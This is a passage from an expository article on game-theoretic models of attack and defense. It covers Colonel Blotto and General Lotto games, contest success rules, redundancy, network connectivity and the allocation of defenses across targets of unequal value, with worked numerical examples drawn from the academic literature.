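Suppose a company has 20 functions that must all keep running. A breach would cost it 1,000 and bring the attacker 10. Then α = 1,000/(10 × 20) = 5, so the attacker stays out 80% of the time and succeeds 10% of the time. The company spends 5 units per function on average, or 100 in total. The attacker spends 5 units one time in five, or 1 on average.

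On average, the defender spends 100 times as much as the attacker, which matches the ratio of v_D to v_A. Putting this ratio into the General Lotto formula also gives a 90% chance of holding every target. To reach 95%, the system must be worth 10n times as much to the defender as a breach is to the attacker, which is 200 times in this case.

If the system becomes more valuable to the company, the company's average spending stays at 100, but the attacker strikes less often. Doubling v_D to 2,000 raises α to 10 and halves the frequency of attacks. If attacks stayed as frequent as before, the company would gain by spending more on defense until attacking was no longer profitable, and the attacker would stop. In equilibrium, attacks are just frequent enough to make each unit of defense worth its cost.

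The company could also spend 200 to put 10 units on every function every time, so that no attack could be profitable. In equilibrium its expected total is also 200, with 100 spent on defense and 100 lost to breaches. A strong defender's expected spending and losses add up to n × v_A, however valuable the system is, so each additional function raises the total by v_A.

When α is below 1, the attacker always attacks. The defender leaves every target undefended with probability 1 − α. Otherwise, it picks a random level of defense between 0 and α × v_A and applies it to every target. If the company in the example stood to lose only 100, α would be 0.5. The company would leave everything undefended half the time, and the attacker would succeed 75% of the time.

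Many earlier models assumed that an attacker would strike one target. Kovenock and Roberson let the attacker choose how many to strike and prove that, when the defender must hold every target, the attacker strikes at most one in any equilibrium. This result depends on the winner-take-all rule. If more force only improves the odds of winning a target, the attacker may do best to strike them all.

### How much backup copies help

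Kovenock and Roberson allow for functions that have several copies and fail only if every copy falls. A function with m copies adds 1/m to exposure, while one with a single copy adds 1. Twenty functions with three copies each therefore count as 20/3, or about 6.7, targets, although there are 60 copies to attack.

Having copies of a function reverses which side needs more resources to increase its strength. To bring down a function with three copies, the attacker has to beat the defender at all three, so it needs 3 more units to add one unit of strength at each copy. The defender can protect just one copy, chosen at random. An attacker that leaves any copy alone risks missing the guarded one.

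For the company in the example, keeping three copies of every function instead of one raises α from 5 to 15. The attacker's chance of success falls from 10% to 3.3%, and the company's average spending on defense falls from 100 to 33. The total expected cost of the conflict falls from 200 to 67. The second copies save 100 in total, or 5 each. The third copies save another 33, or about 1.7 each, so it may be worth buying the second copies but not the third.

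Exposure can also replace n in the General Lotto formula, because backup copies have the same effect there on how much force the attacker needs relative to the defender. For a 95% chance of holding all 20 functions, a defender needs 200 times the attacker's budget without copies and about 67 times with three copies of each function.

Backup copies don't remove the linear growth in what a defender needs. A company with 40 functions in triplicate has twice the exposure of one with 20 in triplicate. To keep exposure constant, a company must increase the copies of each function in proportion to the number of functions, so the number of machines grows with the square of the number of functions. An exposure of 1 requires 4 machines for 2 functions (2 copies each) and 400 machines for 20 functions (20 copies each).

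If 19 functions have three copies each and one has no backup, exposure is 7.3. The function without a backup receives 14% of all attacks, three times as many as each of the others. All these figures assume that the attacker needs separate resources to defeat each copy, which is not true if one exploit works on all of them.

### Objectives between one target and all of them

In many systems, losing one target does some damage but doesn't bring down the whole system. Paarporn and Marden describe a network in which a defender must keep a path open between two points, such as a communication line or a supply route. The defender has to hold every node on at least one path, so the attacker has to break every path.

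Suppose there are three separate paths with four nodes each. The defender can choose one path at random and guard its four nodes, so adding one unit of protection at each node takes 4 units. The attacker must strike one node on each of the three paths, so adding one unit of strength to each strike takes 3. The defender does as well as if it were guarding a single node against an attacker with 4/3 the budget. If budgets only have to be met on average, the defender needs about 13 times the attacker's budget for a 95% chance of keeping a path open. It would need 120 times the attacker's budget for the same chance of holding all 12 nodes.

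Keeping a whole network connected is more demanding. In *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015), the attacker succeeds by removing a *cut set*, a group of nodes whose loss cuts some of the remaining nodes off from the rest. A cut set is minimal if removing only some of its nodes would leave the network connected. Each minimal cut set works like a function with backups, because the defender needs to hold only one of its nodes. If the minimal cut sets don't overlap, exposure is the sum of 1/m over these sets, where m is the number of nodes in each.

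A network with one hub and 99 outer nodes has an exposure of 1, since only losing the hub disconnects the remaining nodes. A chain of 100 nodes has an exposure of 98, because losing any node except the two at the ends splits it. A defender that only needs the surviving nodes to stay connected can therefore gain more by changing the layout than by greatly increasing its budget.

The defender may also care how much of the network survives. *How do you defend a network?* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2017) assumes that larger connected pieces are disproportionately valuable. The defender moves first and pays a fixed cost for each node it makes immune. The attacker sees which nodes are protected, then pays to remove others. If the defender protects anything, it protects either every node or a minimal set that includes at least one node from each group whose removal would be worth the cost to the attacker.

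Cheaper attacks don't always lead to more protection. Dziubiński and Goyal consider a hub with three outer nodes, where a connected piece of k nodes is worth k² and protecting a node costs 3.5. If removing a node costs the attacker between 5 and 13, the defender protects the hub. If it costs between 1 and 5, the defender protects nothing, because the attacker would respond to a protected hub by removing all three outer nodes. If it costs less than 1, the defender protects all four nodes, because the attacker would otherwise remove them all.

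Games with majority objectives are harder to solve. Paarporn and Marden report that researchers have found exact equilibrium strategies only for three targets, and that most work on larger cases, such as the US electoral college, relies on computation. Working out when a defender with a hard budget can be certain of a majority is much easier. If the defender divides its force evenly among 101 targets, the attacker must beat it at 51 of them, which is impossible if the defender's budget is at least 101/51, or about 1.98, times the attacker's. Twice the attacker's budget is enough for any odd number of targets.

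The same calculation works for any number of losses the defender can tolerate. If the defender can tolerate f losses, the attacker has to win f + 1 targets, and dividing the defender's force evenly is certain to prevent this when the budget ratio is at least n/(f + 1). With 100 targets, a defender that can't tolerate any losses needs a ratio of 100. If it can tolerate one loss it needs 50, and if it can tolerate nine it needs 10.

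## What changes when extra force only improves the odds?

Under the winner-take-all rule, a defender with 10 units at a target always stops an attacker with 9. In many real contests, that defender would be only a slight favorite. When extra force only improves the odds, the two sides may no longer need to randomize. A defender that must hold every target usually needs a larger advantage than under winner-take-all, and the attacker may do best to strike all the targets at once.

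### How decisive a small edge is

The *ratio rule* covers the range between pure chance and certain victory for the stronger side. If the defender has x units at a target and the attacker has y,

defender's chance of holding the target = x^r/(x^r + y^r)

The exponent r determines how much an advantage in force improves the odds of winning. The defender's odds are (x/y)^r to 1, so a defender with twice the attacker's force has odds of 2 to 1 when r = 1 (the lottery rule) and 4 to 1 when r = 2. As r grows without limit, the ratio rule approaches winner-take-all. At r = 0, force makes no difference and each side wins half the time.

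| r | Chance with 10% more force | Chance with twice the force | Chance with ten times the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 99% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

*Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) illustrates r with examples from military history. Trenches and dispersed machine guns in the First World War kept either side from gaining a large advantage, which corresponds to a low r. Aircraft, tanks and mechanized infantry in the Second World War let both sides concentrate firepower quickly, so superior force counted for more.

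### When every target counts separately

Lawrence Friedman, who worked for M&M's Candies, studied this game as an advertising problem. In *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures*, Friedman (1958) asked how firms should divide their budgets among areas and media. Under the lottery rule with fixed budgets, both sides should divide their resources in proportion to the value of the targets, so equally valuable targets get equal amounts. Each side then wins a share of the total value equal to its share of the total resources:

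defender's share = X/(X + Y)

Suppose the defender divides its force X evenly among n equal targets. Each unit the attacker adds at a target raises its chance of winning there by less than the unit before, so the attacker does best to spread its force evenly too. The same reasoning applies to the defender. Since an even split is each side's best reply to the other's, neither gains by randomizing.

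The weaker side does better under the lottery rule than under winner-take-all. If the defender has 200 units and the attacker has 120, with 8 targets, the attacker wins 120/320 of the value, or 3 targets on average instead of 2.4. An attacker with 25 units, which wins nothing under winner-take-all with hard budgets, wins a ninth of the value under the lottery rule, or about 0.9 targets.

*Multi-Item Contests* (Robson, 2005) extends the result to any r above 0 and up to 1. The even split remains an equilibrium, and the defender's share becomes X^r/(X^r + Y^r). A higher r helps the richer side. To keep 95% of the value, the defender needs 19 times the attacker's budget at r = 1 and 361 times at r = 0.5. The number of targets doesn't affect the defender's share, as under winner-take-all.

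Robson also lets r differ between targets and one side have a built-in advantage at some of them. If the targets are equally valuable, both sides allocate force in proportion to r × p × (1 − p), where p is the defender's chance of holding the target. Both sides therefore put more force into close contests than lopsided ones. If two sides with equal budgets fight over one target with r = 1 and another with r = 0.5, and neither has a built-in advantage, both put two thirds of their force on the first.

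When r is above 1, the first few units at a target achieve little, so a weak attacker may do better to leave some targets alone. By r = 2, the attacker's share has fallen to the winner-take-all level if each side has to keep to its budget only on average. In the game of 200 units against 120, the defender can put 25 on every target. The attacker's chance of winning a target with y units is then y²/(y² + 25²), which is never more than y/50, so 120 units win at most 2.4 targets on average. The attacker reaches that limit by attacking each target with probability 0.6 and sending 25 units to each one it attacks, which wins half of these contests.

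The guerrilla strategy therefore returns well before the larger force is certain to win. In a comment on Hausken's work, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) describe a similar threshold for a single contest in which both sides buy force. If both sides value the prize equally, the contest has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as winner-take-all whenever r is above 2.

### When the defender must hold every target

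Suppose a defender has 100 units for ten targets and puts 10 on each. An attacker with 10 units can send them all to one target or one to each. The table gives the defender's chance of holding all ten.

| r | Attack on one target | Attack on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 50% | 91% |

An attack on one target always succeeds half the time, because it meets an equal force. At r = 1, the attacker does better by spreading its force across all ten targets. Each target then holds with probability 10/11, and all ten hold with probability (10/11)^10, or 0.39, so the attacker takes at least one with probability 0.61.

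Diminishing returns at each target explain the difference. At r = 1, the first unit sent against 10 defending units has a 9.1% chance of winning, while the tenth unit sent to the same target adds only 2.6 percentage points. An attacker with ten units therefore does better to send one to each of ten targets. At r = 2, returns increase over this range. The first unit has a 1% chance and the tenth adds 5 percentage points, so the attacker should concentrate its force. An attacker at r = 2 does better to split its force only when the total is more than about 2.8 times what the defender has on each target.

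No other division beats the even attack at r = 1. If the attacker sends y_c units to target c, the defender holds everything with probability

1/[(1 + y_1/10) × (1 + y_2/10) × … × (1 + y_10/10)].

When the y_c have a fixed sum, the product in the denominator is largest if they are all equal. The defender also faces diminishing returns, so its best reply to an even attack is an even defense. Hausken's solution for fixed budgets at r = 1 likewise gives a holding probability of [X/(X + Y)]^n when the two sides have equal unit costs.

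This is the opposite of the winner-take-all result, where the attacker never strikes more than one target. However, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2017) found in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* that attackers in laboratory games under the lottery rule often struck only one.

Saving up for a surge doesn't help the attacker at r = 1 either. It breaks through 61% of the time if it always sends 10 units, but only 42% of the time if it sends 20 units half the time and nothing otherwise.

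### Buying force under the lottery rule

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, solved the r = 1 game in which each side buys as much force as it wants. As before, the system is worth v_D to the defender, a breach is worth v_A to the attacker, and each unit of force costs 1. If v_D is at least (n − 1) × v_A, both sides spread a fixed amount evenly over all the targets, and the defender holds all of them with probability [v_D/(v_D + v_A)]^n.

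The company in the previous section has 20 essential functions and loses 1,000 in a breach that is worth 10 to the attacker. Under winner-take-all, the attacker stays out 80% of the time and succeeds 10% of the time. Under the lottery rule, the attacker always attacks all 20 functions, with about 0.08 units each, and succeeds 18% of the time. The company's defense spending rises from 100 to 162, and the sum of its spending and expected losses rises from 200 to 343.

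If v_D is below (n − 1) × v_A, the defender sometimes gives up without spending anything. Suppose the company would lose only 100 in a breach, which is less than 19 × 10 = 190. It then defends 53% of the time. Each time, it spends about 36 for a 36% chance of saving a system worth 100, so it only breaks even. The attacker succeeds 81% of the time overall. Clark and Konrad found that with enough targets, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage at each one.

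Hausken tried to solve the same game for any value of r. He wrote down the conditions under which neither side gains from a small change in its force at any target, then solved them. In his solution, the attacker spreads its force over all the targets regardless of r.

Kovenock and Roberson showed that this solution fails for much of its claimed range, because a plan that no small change would improve can still be worse than doing nothing. For the company that stands to lose 1,000, under Hausken's formulas at r = 2, the attacker spends 0.04 in total for a 0.2% chance of winning 10, which is worth 0.02. The attacker would do better to stay out, so this cannot be an equilibrium. When both sides have the same stakes and costs, the solution holds only if n × r is at most 2, so with 20 targets r can be no higher than 0.1.

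Hausken assumes that in such cases the losing side drops out and the other side wins almost the full value by spending a tiny amount. Kovenock and Roberson point out that this isn't an equilibrium either, because the side that dropped out could return and win by spending slightly more. In a reply, Hausken (2010) objected that the main section of their comment added nothing to the original analysis. But their argument about dropping out is sound, and it matters for the many later papers that Kovenock and Roberson list as assuming an even split for any r. In the cases that Hausken's solution doesn't cover, at least one side has to randomize. Clark and Konrad solved the game for r = 1, and Kovenock and Roberson had earlier solved it for winner-take-all, but in 2012 Kovenock and Roberson still described the general case between the two as open.

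### The advantage needed for a 95% chance

With fixed budgets, we can calculate how much an evenly spread defense needs against the attacker's best reply. With ten targets and r = 1, a defender who wants a 95% chance of holding all ten against an even attack needs a 99.49% chance (0.95^(1/10)) of holding each one, or odds of about 195 to 1. When r = 1 and both sides spread evenly, the odds at each target equal the budget ratio, so the defender needs about 195 times the attacker's budget.

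At r = 0.5, the odds equal the square root of the budget ratio. The defender still needs odds of about 195 to 1 at each target, which now requires a budget ratio of about 38,000 to 1.

At r = 2, the attacker puts everything on one target, and the defender needs odds of 19 to 1 there. This requires √19, or about 4.4, times the attacker's whole force at that target. Since the defender doesn't know which target the attacker will choose, it needs this much at all ten, so its total force must be about 44 times the attacker's.

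In general, the ratio needed to hold n targets with probability h is

[1/(h^(−1/n) − 1)]^(1/r) when r is 1 or less

n × [h/(1 − h)]^(1/r) when r is high enough for the attacker to concentrate.

The first expression is about (19.5n)^(1/r) when h is 95%. The required ratio therefore grows in proportion to n^(1/r) when r is below 1, and in proportion to n when r is 1 or more.

| r | 10 targets | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
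|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38,000 | 3.8 million | 380 million |
| 1 | 195 | 1,950 | 19,500 |
| 2 | 44 | 436 | 4,360 |
| 4 | 21 | 209 | 2,090 |
| Winner-take-all | 10 | 95 to 97.5 | 950 to 975 |

All these figures are for hard budgets. At these ratios, an uneven defense would do no better than an even one against an attacker that spreads evenly (when r is 1 or less) or picks one target at random (when r is 2 or 4). When r is above 1 and the ratio is much lower, an even defense may not be best.

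The large requirement at r = 1 comes mostly from the uncertainty of each contest. At a ratio of 195, an attacker that strikes only one target succeeds 4.9% of the time, compared with 5% if it strikes all ten. Spreading the attack matters much more when the two sides are closer in strength, as in the example with a ratio of 10.

If the attacker can save up, the figure for ten targets at r = 2 rises from 44 to 100, the same as under winner-take-all with average budgets. Suppose the defender spreads 100 units evenly across the ten targets and the attacker has 1 unit on average. The attacker can then strike one target with 10 units one time in ten. Since the target also has 10 units, the attacker wins half of these strikes, or 5% of the time overall. At r = 1 or below, saving gives the attacker no advantage, so the figures in the table stay the same.

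Backup copies can bring the guerrilla strategy back at r = 1. If the defender with 100 units and ten targets gives each target a second copy that the attacker must also defeat, it has 5 units on each of 20 copies. Spreading 10 units over all 20 gives the attacker only an 8% chance of success, while putting 5 units on each copy of a single target gives it a 25% chance. The second copies therefore raise the holding probability from 39% to 75% without increasing the defender's budget, as long as the contests at the two copies are independent.

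### Which rule fits a real contest

Records of past contests can help in choosing r. If a side with half its opponent's force wins one time in three, r is about 1. If it wins one time in five, r is about 2, and if it wins one time in seventeen, r is about 4. In general, r is the logarithm of the stronger side's odds of winning divided by the logarithm of the ratio of its force to its opponent's.

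Without such records, the sources of uncertainty give some guidance on which rule to use. Kovenock and Roberson's survey associates the winner-take-all rule with contests where chance plays little part, or where the model already includes everything that affects the outcome. Paarporn and Marden suggest the lottery rule for electronic warfare and efforts to prevent jamming, where more investment makes a countermeasure more likely to work but the outcome of each engagement remains uncertain.

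Repeating a contest can help or hurt the stronger side, depending on how many wins each side needs. Suppose whoever wins most of 25 independent skirmishes controls the target. Each skirmish follows the lottery rule, so a defender with twice the attacker's force has a two-thirds chance of winning each one. The defender then keeps the target 96% of the time, which makes the whole contest about as decisive as a single contest with r = 4.5.

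Repetition works against the defender if the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Suppose both sides have their full forces available every week, the attacker strikes all ten targets each time, and the lottery rule applies. Holding every target for 52 weeks is then like holding 520 targets once, and the defender needs about 10,100 times the attacker's force for a 95% chance of doing so. Under winner-take-all with hard budgets, a defender with 10 times the attacker's force is certain to hold all ten targets in any week, so further attempts make no difference.

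The best allocation also depends on whether the attacker can use the same force again after winning. *A Colonel Blotto Gladiator Game* (Rinott, Scarsini and Yu, 2012) studies two teams that each divide a fixed total strength among their fighters. The fighters duel one at a time under the lottery rule, and the winner of each duel stays on at full strength until one team has nobody left. A much weaker team should give all its strength to one fighter. If each team has ten fighters and one team has twice the other's total strength, the weaker team wins 16% of the time by concentrating its strength and 6% by spreading it evenly. Concentrating is better here, despite diminishing returns in each duel, because a strong fighter can use the same strength in every duel.

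Thresholds also favor concentration. A wall that is too high for the attacker's ladders stops every attempt, and a lower one may stop none, so winner-take-all describes that contest better. A minimum attack size can also favor concentration, even when the outcome above the minimum is uncertain. If an attack needs at least 5 units to have any chance, an attacker with 10 can strike at most two of the ten targets in the earlier example. At r = 1, striking two gives it a 56% chance of success, compared with 61% for striking all ten without the minimum and 50% for striking one.

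The ratio rule also implies that an undefended target falls to any attack, however small. This is unrealistic for a target that is hard to find or sturdy without guards. Hausken describes an alternative, the difference rule, in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two forces, so an undefended target has some chance of surviving. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, whom Hausken quotes, thought this rule fitted conflicts with refuges, poor information or attackers who tire. He preferred the ratio rule for open battlefields where both sides are fully informed.

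## How should defenses be spread when targets differ in value?

If the attacker will strike only one target, the defender should protect the most valuable target first and add others as its budget grows, keeping the expected losses at the protected targets equal. Minor targets may get no protection. If the attacker can divide its force among many targets, even minor targets need some protection, roughly in proportion to their value.

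### Leveling the attacker's options

Suppose the attacker sees how the defender has protected each target, then picks one to attack. An attacker who succeeds with probability p at a target worth v expects to gain v × p, so it attacks where this product is largest. If the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, extra protection helps only at the targets where v × p is largest, because protection elsewhere doesn't change the attacker's choice.

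This gives a simple procedure:

1. Rank the targets by value.
2. Defend the most valuable one until its expected loss falls to the value of the next.
3. Defend both, keeping their expected losses equal, until these fall to the value of the next target down. Continue in this way until the defense runs out.

Every target worth less than the final level stays undefended, because the attacker would not choose it even if success were certain.

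Suppose a defender has 2 units of defense to divide among a power plant worth 10, a warehouse worth 5 and an office worth 1. An attack on a target with d units succeeds with probability e^(−d), so each unit cuts the chance of success by about 63%. The first ln(10/5) = 0.69 units go to the plant, which brings its expected loss from an attack down to 5, the same as the undefended warehouse's. The plant and the warehouse then share the remaining 1.31 units equally. The plant ends up with 1.35 units, the warehouse with 0.65 and the office with none, and the attacker expects to gain 2.6 at either defended target.

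No other division does better, because reducing the worst expected loss below 2.6 would take more than 1.35 units at the plant and more than 0.65 at the warehouse, more in total than the defender has. Splitting the defense equally among the three targets gives a worst expected loss of 5.1, and putting everything on the plant gives 5, because the attacker turns to the warehouse. Dividing the defense in proportion to value gives 2.9, close to the best possible.

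| Total defense | Plant | Warehouse | Office | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 6.07 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 2.60 |
| 3.91 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 2.31 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The office first gets protection when the total exceeds ln(10) + ln(5), or about 3.91. The plant's share of the defense falls from 100% to 50% over the range in the table. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker-Defender Game with Budget Constraints* also reports that, in a game with several attacks, the most valuable target should get a larger share when the defender's budget is low.

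The procedure also works with other contest rules. Under the lottery rule, an attacker with 1 unit of force succeeds against a target with d units of defense with probability 1/(1 + d). The defender then puts 1.67 of its 2 units at the plant and 0.33 at the warehouse, and the worst expected loss is 3.75. Extra defense reduces the risk more slowly under this rule, so the office gets nothing until the defender has 13 units in total.

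To keep the worst expected loss at L, the defender in the first example needs ln(v/L) units of defense for each target whose value v is greater than L. A defender who can accept an expected loss of 2.6 could add a thousand offices worth 1 each without needing more defense, but a second power plant would require another 1.35 units. As long as the attacker strikes only once, the defense needed grows with the number of targets worth more than the acceptable loss.

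### When the attacker can divide its force

In the General Lotto game with a counting objective, the attacker can fight for every target at once. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) gives the equilibrium for targets of unequal value, in which each side's average allocation to a target is proportional to that target's value.

Suppose the defender has 16 units for the plant, warehouse and office, and the attacker has 8. On average, the defender places 10 units on the plant, 5 on the warehouse and 1 on the office. Both sides randomize as they would with equal targets. The defender draws each amount between zero and twice its average, and the attacker leaves each target alone half the time. The attacker's share is still a quarter of the total value, or 4 out of 16.

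The office needs protection in this example because the attacker can take it without giving up the plant. If the office were always undefended, a tiny force could win it. The defender therefore has to make the attacker's gain per unit of force equal at all three targets. Each attacking unit raises the chance of winning by 1/20 at the plant, 1/10 at the warehouse and 1/2 at the office, so it adds 0.5 to the attacker's expected winnings wherever it is sent.

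Spending in proportion to each target's value is also the solution under the lottery rule, as Friedman found for advertising. Paarporn and Marden report that it is best for defenses placed publicly before a General Lotto game.

Unequal values are harder to handle when budgets are hard limits, because an attacker with only 8 units can't send close to 20 to the plant. Bichler and Ghosh explain that the General Lotto solution carries over exactly when no target's share of the total value exceeds half the ratio of the weaker side's budget to the stronger side's. With 8 units against 16, the limit is 25%, and the plant accounts for 62.5% of the value. Equal budgets would raise the limit to 50%, which the plant would still exceed.

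Earlier results covered fewer cases. Thomas's 2018 work on unequal values, which Bichler and Ghosh cite, dealt with equal budgets. Kovenock and Roberson, who published a later version of their paper in 2021, gave a condition that allows unequal budgets but requires several targets of each value. For example, if one side has twice the other's budget and both sides agree on values, there must be at least four targets of each value. When one target is too valuable for the General Lotto solution to apply to the Blotto game, the two sides need different distributions. Paarporn and Marden wrote that exact solutions for the general case remained elusive, though Bichler and Ghosh's algorithm can now approximate them.

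### When the two sides disagree about value

An attacker may have goals other than doing the most damage. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) points out that terrorists may value a target for propaganda, and gives the Statue of Liberty as an example.

Suppose the attacker values the office at 10, the warehouse at 5 and the plant at 1, while the defender still values them at 1, 5 and 10. If the defender equalizes its own expected losses, it leaves the office undefended, so the attacker strikes there and is certain to succeed. The defender loses 1, and the 1.35 units it placed at the plant do not reduce that loss.

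A defender who knew what the attacker wanted would put 1.35 units on the office, 0.65 on the warehouse and none on the plant. The attacker would then expect to gain 2.6 from striking either the office or the warehouse. The defender would lose only 0.26 on average from an attack on the office, but 2.6 from one on the warehouse. The defender can steer the attacker to the office by moving a very small amount of defense from the office to the warehouse.

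Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves in general that a defender who allocates a fixed budget first should make the attacker's best payoff as small as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently. The defender's own values don't affect the allocation. They matter only when several targets are equally attractive to the attacker. In equilibrium, the attacker then strikes the one where an attack harms the defender least.

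Relying on the attacker's values is risky if the defender may have misjudged them. The table shows the defender's expected loss in the example.

| Defender levels losses using | Attacker shares the defender's values | Attacker has the reversed values |
|---|---|---|
| its own values | 2.6 | 1 |
| the reversed values | 10 | 0.26 |

Between these two plans, the defender should choose the one based on the reversed values only if it is more than 91% sure that the attacker holds them. Over much of the range of confidence, a compromise is better than either plan. Moving some defense to the office becomes worthwhile once the defender is about 57% sure. At 70%, the best plan puts 0.39 units there, but this reduces the expected loss only from 1.48 to 1.42.

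If the defender allocates its defenses according to its own values, its expected loss from any single attack is at most 2.6, whatever the attacker wants. But this guarantee depends on the accuracy of the defender's estimates. If the office turns out to hold the only copies of records worth 8, an attack on it causes a loss of 8 instead of the estimated 1. The defender therefore has reason to recheck its estimate for a target it considers minor but an attacker prizes before leaving that target open.

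When both sides allocate at the same time, disagreement about what targets are worth can also let each side win more of what it values. Kovenock and Roberson give an example of a General Lotto game with equal budgets. The two sides agree on the value of a tenth of the targets, and each values half of the remaining targets nine times as highly as the other side does. In one equilibrium, each side wins 82% of the total value by its own valuation, because each concentrates on the targets it values most. If they agreed on the value of every target, each would win half.

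There are also four other equilibria. In the most lopsided ones, one side wins 93% of its value and the other wins 54%. The favored side contests about 69% of the targets its rival prizes, which forces the rival to spend heavily protecting them. The rival contests only about 2% of the favored side's prized targets. A defender can't tell from the budgets and values alone which side will end up in the better position.

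This problem does not arise in Powell's game, where the defender plays the same allocation in every equilibrium. *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* also finds an essentially unique equilibrium when the defender moves first, even though the attacker's values are private. Disagreement about the targets' values also makes equilibria hard to compute. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) proves this for games with several players, even if each has only three units.

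### How protecting one target moves attacks to another

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) studies a defender who has only a probability distribution for how the attacker values the targets. The attacker sees the defenses and strikes the target with the highest expected payoff. In the two-target version that Bier's report describes, the defender cannot make either target perfectly safe at a finite cost.

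Neither side needs to randomize in this game. The attacker knows its own values and picks the best target, but the defender doesn't know those values and so faces a probability of attack at each target. Protecting one target lowers the probability of an attack there and raises it at the other.

The defender can therefore lose by making a minor target safer, even if the protection is free. Suppose an attack on the plant succeeds half the time and the defender can't change that. The defender also believes that the probability of an attack on each target is proportional to the attack's chance of success there. (This is the case if it regards the attacker's two values as independent draws from the same exponential distribution.) With the office undefended, the attacker strikes the plant a third of the time, and the defender's expected loss is

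1/3 × 0.5 × 10 + 2/3 × 1 × 1 = 2.33.

If the defender cuts the chance of a successful attack on the office to 10%, the attacker strikes the plant five times out of six. The expected loss rises to 4.18 because the office now draws fewer attacks away from the plant.

Bier notes that any target, however important, can be overprotected relative to the others. Suppose the defender has two plants worth 10 each, and attacks on either succeed half the time. Strengthening one plant until attacks on it succeed about 21% of the time reduces the expected loss from 5 to 4.1. Strengthening it further raises the loss, which would return to 5 if the plant became invulnerable, because every attack would then go to the other plant.

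Similar shifts can happen outside the model. Bier imagines a costly technology that makes buildings of more than 100 stories invulnerable. If terrorists moved on to buildings of 99 stories, the owners of the tallest buildings would gain a great deal, but society would gain very little. Owners who ignore the risk they pass on to others will tend to spend too much on such protection.

*Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) studies a defender who knows more than the attacker about which sites are vulnerable. Extra spending on a vulnerable site makes it safer, but may also reveal its weakness to the attacker.

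So far the attacker has always struck somewhere, but if attacking has a cost, protection can also deter the attacker from striking at all. Suppose an attack costs 1, in the same units as the values of the plant, warehouse and office, and both sides agree on those values. A total defense of 3.91 lowers the attacker's expected payoff from every target to 1 or less, so no attack is profitable. If an attack costs 2, a total defense of 2.53 is enough.

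Bier finds that higher attack costs can increase or reduce the amount a defender should spend. When these costs are low, raising them makes deterrence possible and protection more worthwhile. When they are already high, attacks are unlikely and extra protection adds little benefit.

### Should a defender protect only its most valuable targets?

Bier criticizes earlier models for advising defenders to spend their whole security budget on one defense. No one would spend it all on smallpox, for example, however terrible an outbreak would be, because terrorists may be unable to obtain the virus or unwilling to release it.

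Concentrating on the top target can still be right when the budget is small and that target is worth far more than the others. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Wang and Bier, 2012) lists expected property losses from terrorism for ten US urban areas, including $413 million for New York, $115 million for Chicago, $57 million for San Francisco and $6.7 million for Seattle, the lowest of the ten. Suppose attackers shared these values and each unit of defense cut the chance of success by 63%, as before. New York would get all the defense until the total reached 1.28 units. San Francisco, third in value, would get its first protection when the total reached 2.68 units, and Seattle at about 15.

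Political pressure often favors spreading money more evenly. Bier describes a US program of the early 2000s that guaranteed every state 0.75% of its terrorism preparedness grants, so about 40% of the money was split equally regardless of risk. With one plant, one warehouse and one office, dividing 40% of the 2 units equally would raise the worst expected loss from 2.6 to 3.0. With 48 offices instead of one, it would rise to 3.8, because most of the equal shares would go to places the attacker had no reason to strike.

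The case for concentrating defenses is weaker when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. Wang and Bier used rankings from two hypothetical intelligence experts to estimate how much terrorists might care about different features of a city. One expert ranked Houston fourth as a target and Philadelphia last, but when the model included only property losses and population, Philadelphia received relatively high funding and Houston only a modest amount. About 40% of the weight in the estimated preferences fell on features the model left out. Adding air departures and bridge traffic reduced this to 18% and brought the funding much closer to the expert's ranking. Better information about the attacker can therefore change which targets deserve protection, even if the damage from losing them stays the same.

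A defender with many similar targets may do best to defend none of them. Suppose every target is worth 50 to both sides, each unit of defense costs 1, and the attacker will strike once. With 10 targets, the defender should spend 1.61 on each, or 16 in total, which leaves an expected loss of 10. With 50 or more, it should spend nothing, because another unit at every target would cost at least 50 and could save at most 50. Bier calls defending large numbers of individual assets "a hopeless task". Bier and colleagues show that a single defender facing many targets it can't tell apart should leave them all undefended.

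Raising the cost of attacking may work better in such cases. If a thousand targets are worth 10 each and an attack costs 1, the defender needs about 2,300 units to deter attacks. Raising the attack's cost to 2 reduces this to about 1,600. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) also considers border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which can protect every site if they succeed.

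Much of this advice depends on the assumption that the attacker strikes only once. Kovenock and Roberson criticize Powell, Bier and others for making it. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker-Defender Game with Budget Constraints* finds that a defender who wrongly expects a single attack suffers higher losses.

How much the mistake adds to the expected loss depends on the contest rule. With success probability e^(−d), the leveled defense of the plant, warehouse and office is also best against two simultaneous attacks, although the expected loss doubles to 5.2. With 1/(1 + d), leveling gives an expected loss of 7.50 from two attacks, while a more even split of 1.34 and 0.66 between the plant and warehouse gives 7.29. The difference is small here, and both splits leave the office undefended. But leaving a thousand such offices undefended would be a serious weakness if an attacker could strike hundreds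 of them at once.

Protecting only the most valuable targets also fails if the targets depend on one another but the defender has valued them separately. If the plant can't run without the warehouse's fuel or the office's computers, losing any one of the three means a loss of at least 10. The defender should then divide its 2 units equally, and its worst expected loss is 5.1 instead of 2.6.

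## Does it help the defender to keep its allocation secret?

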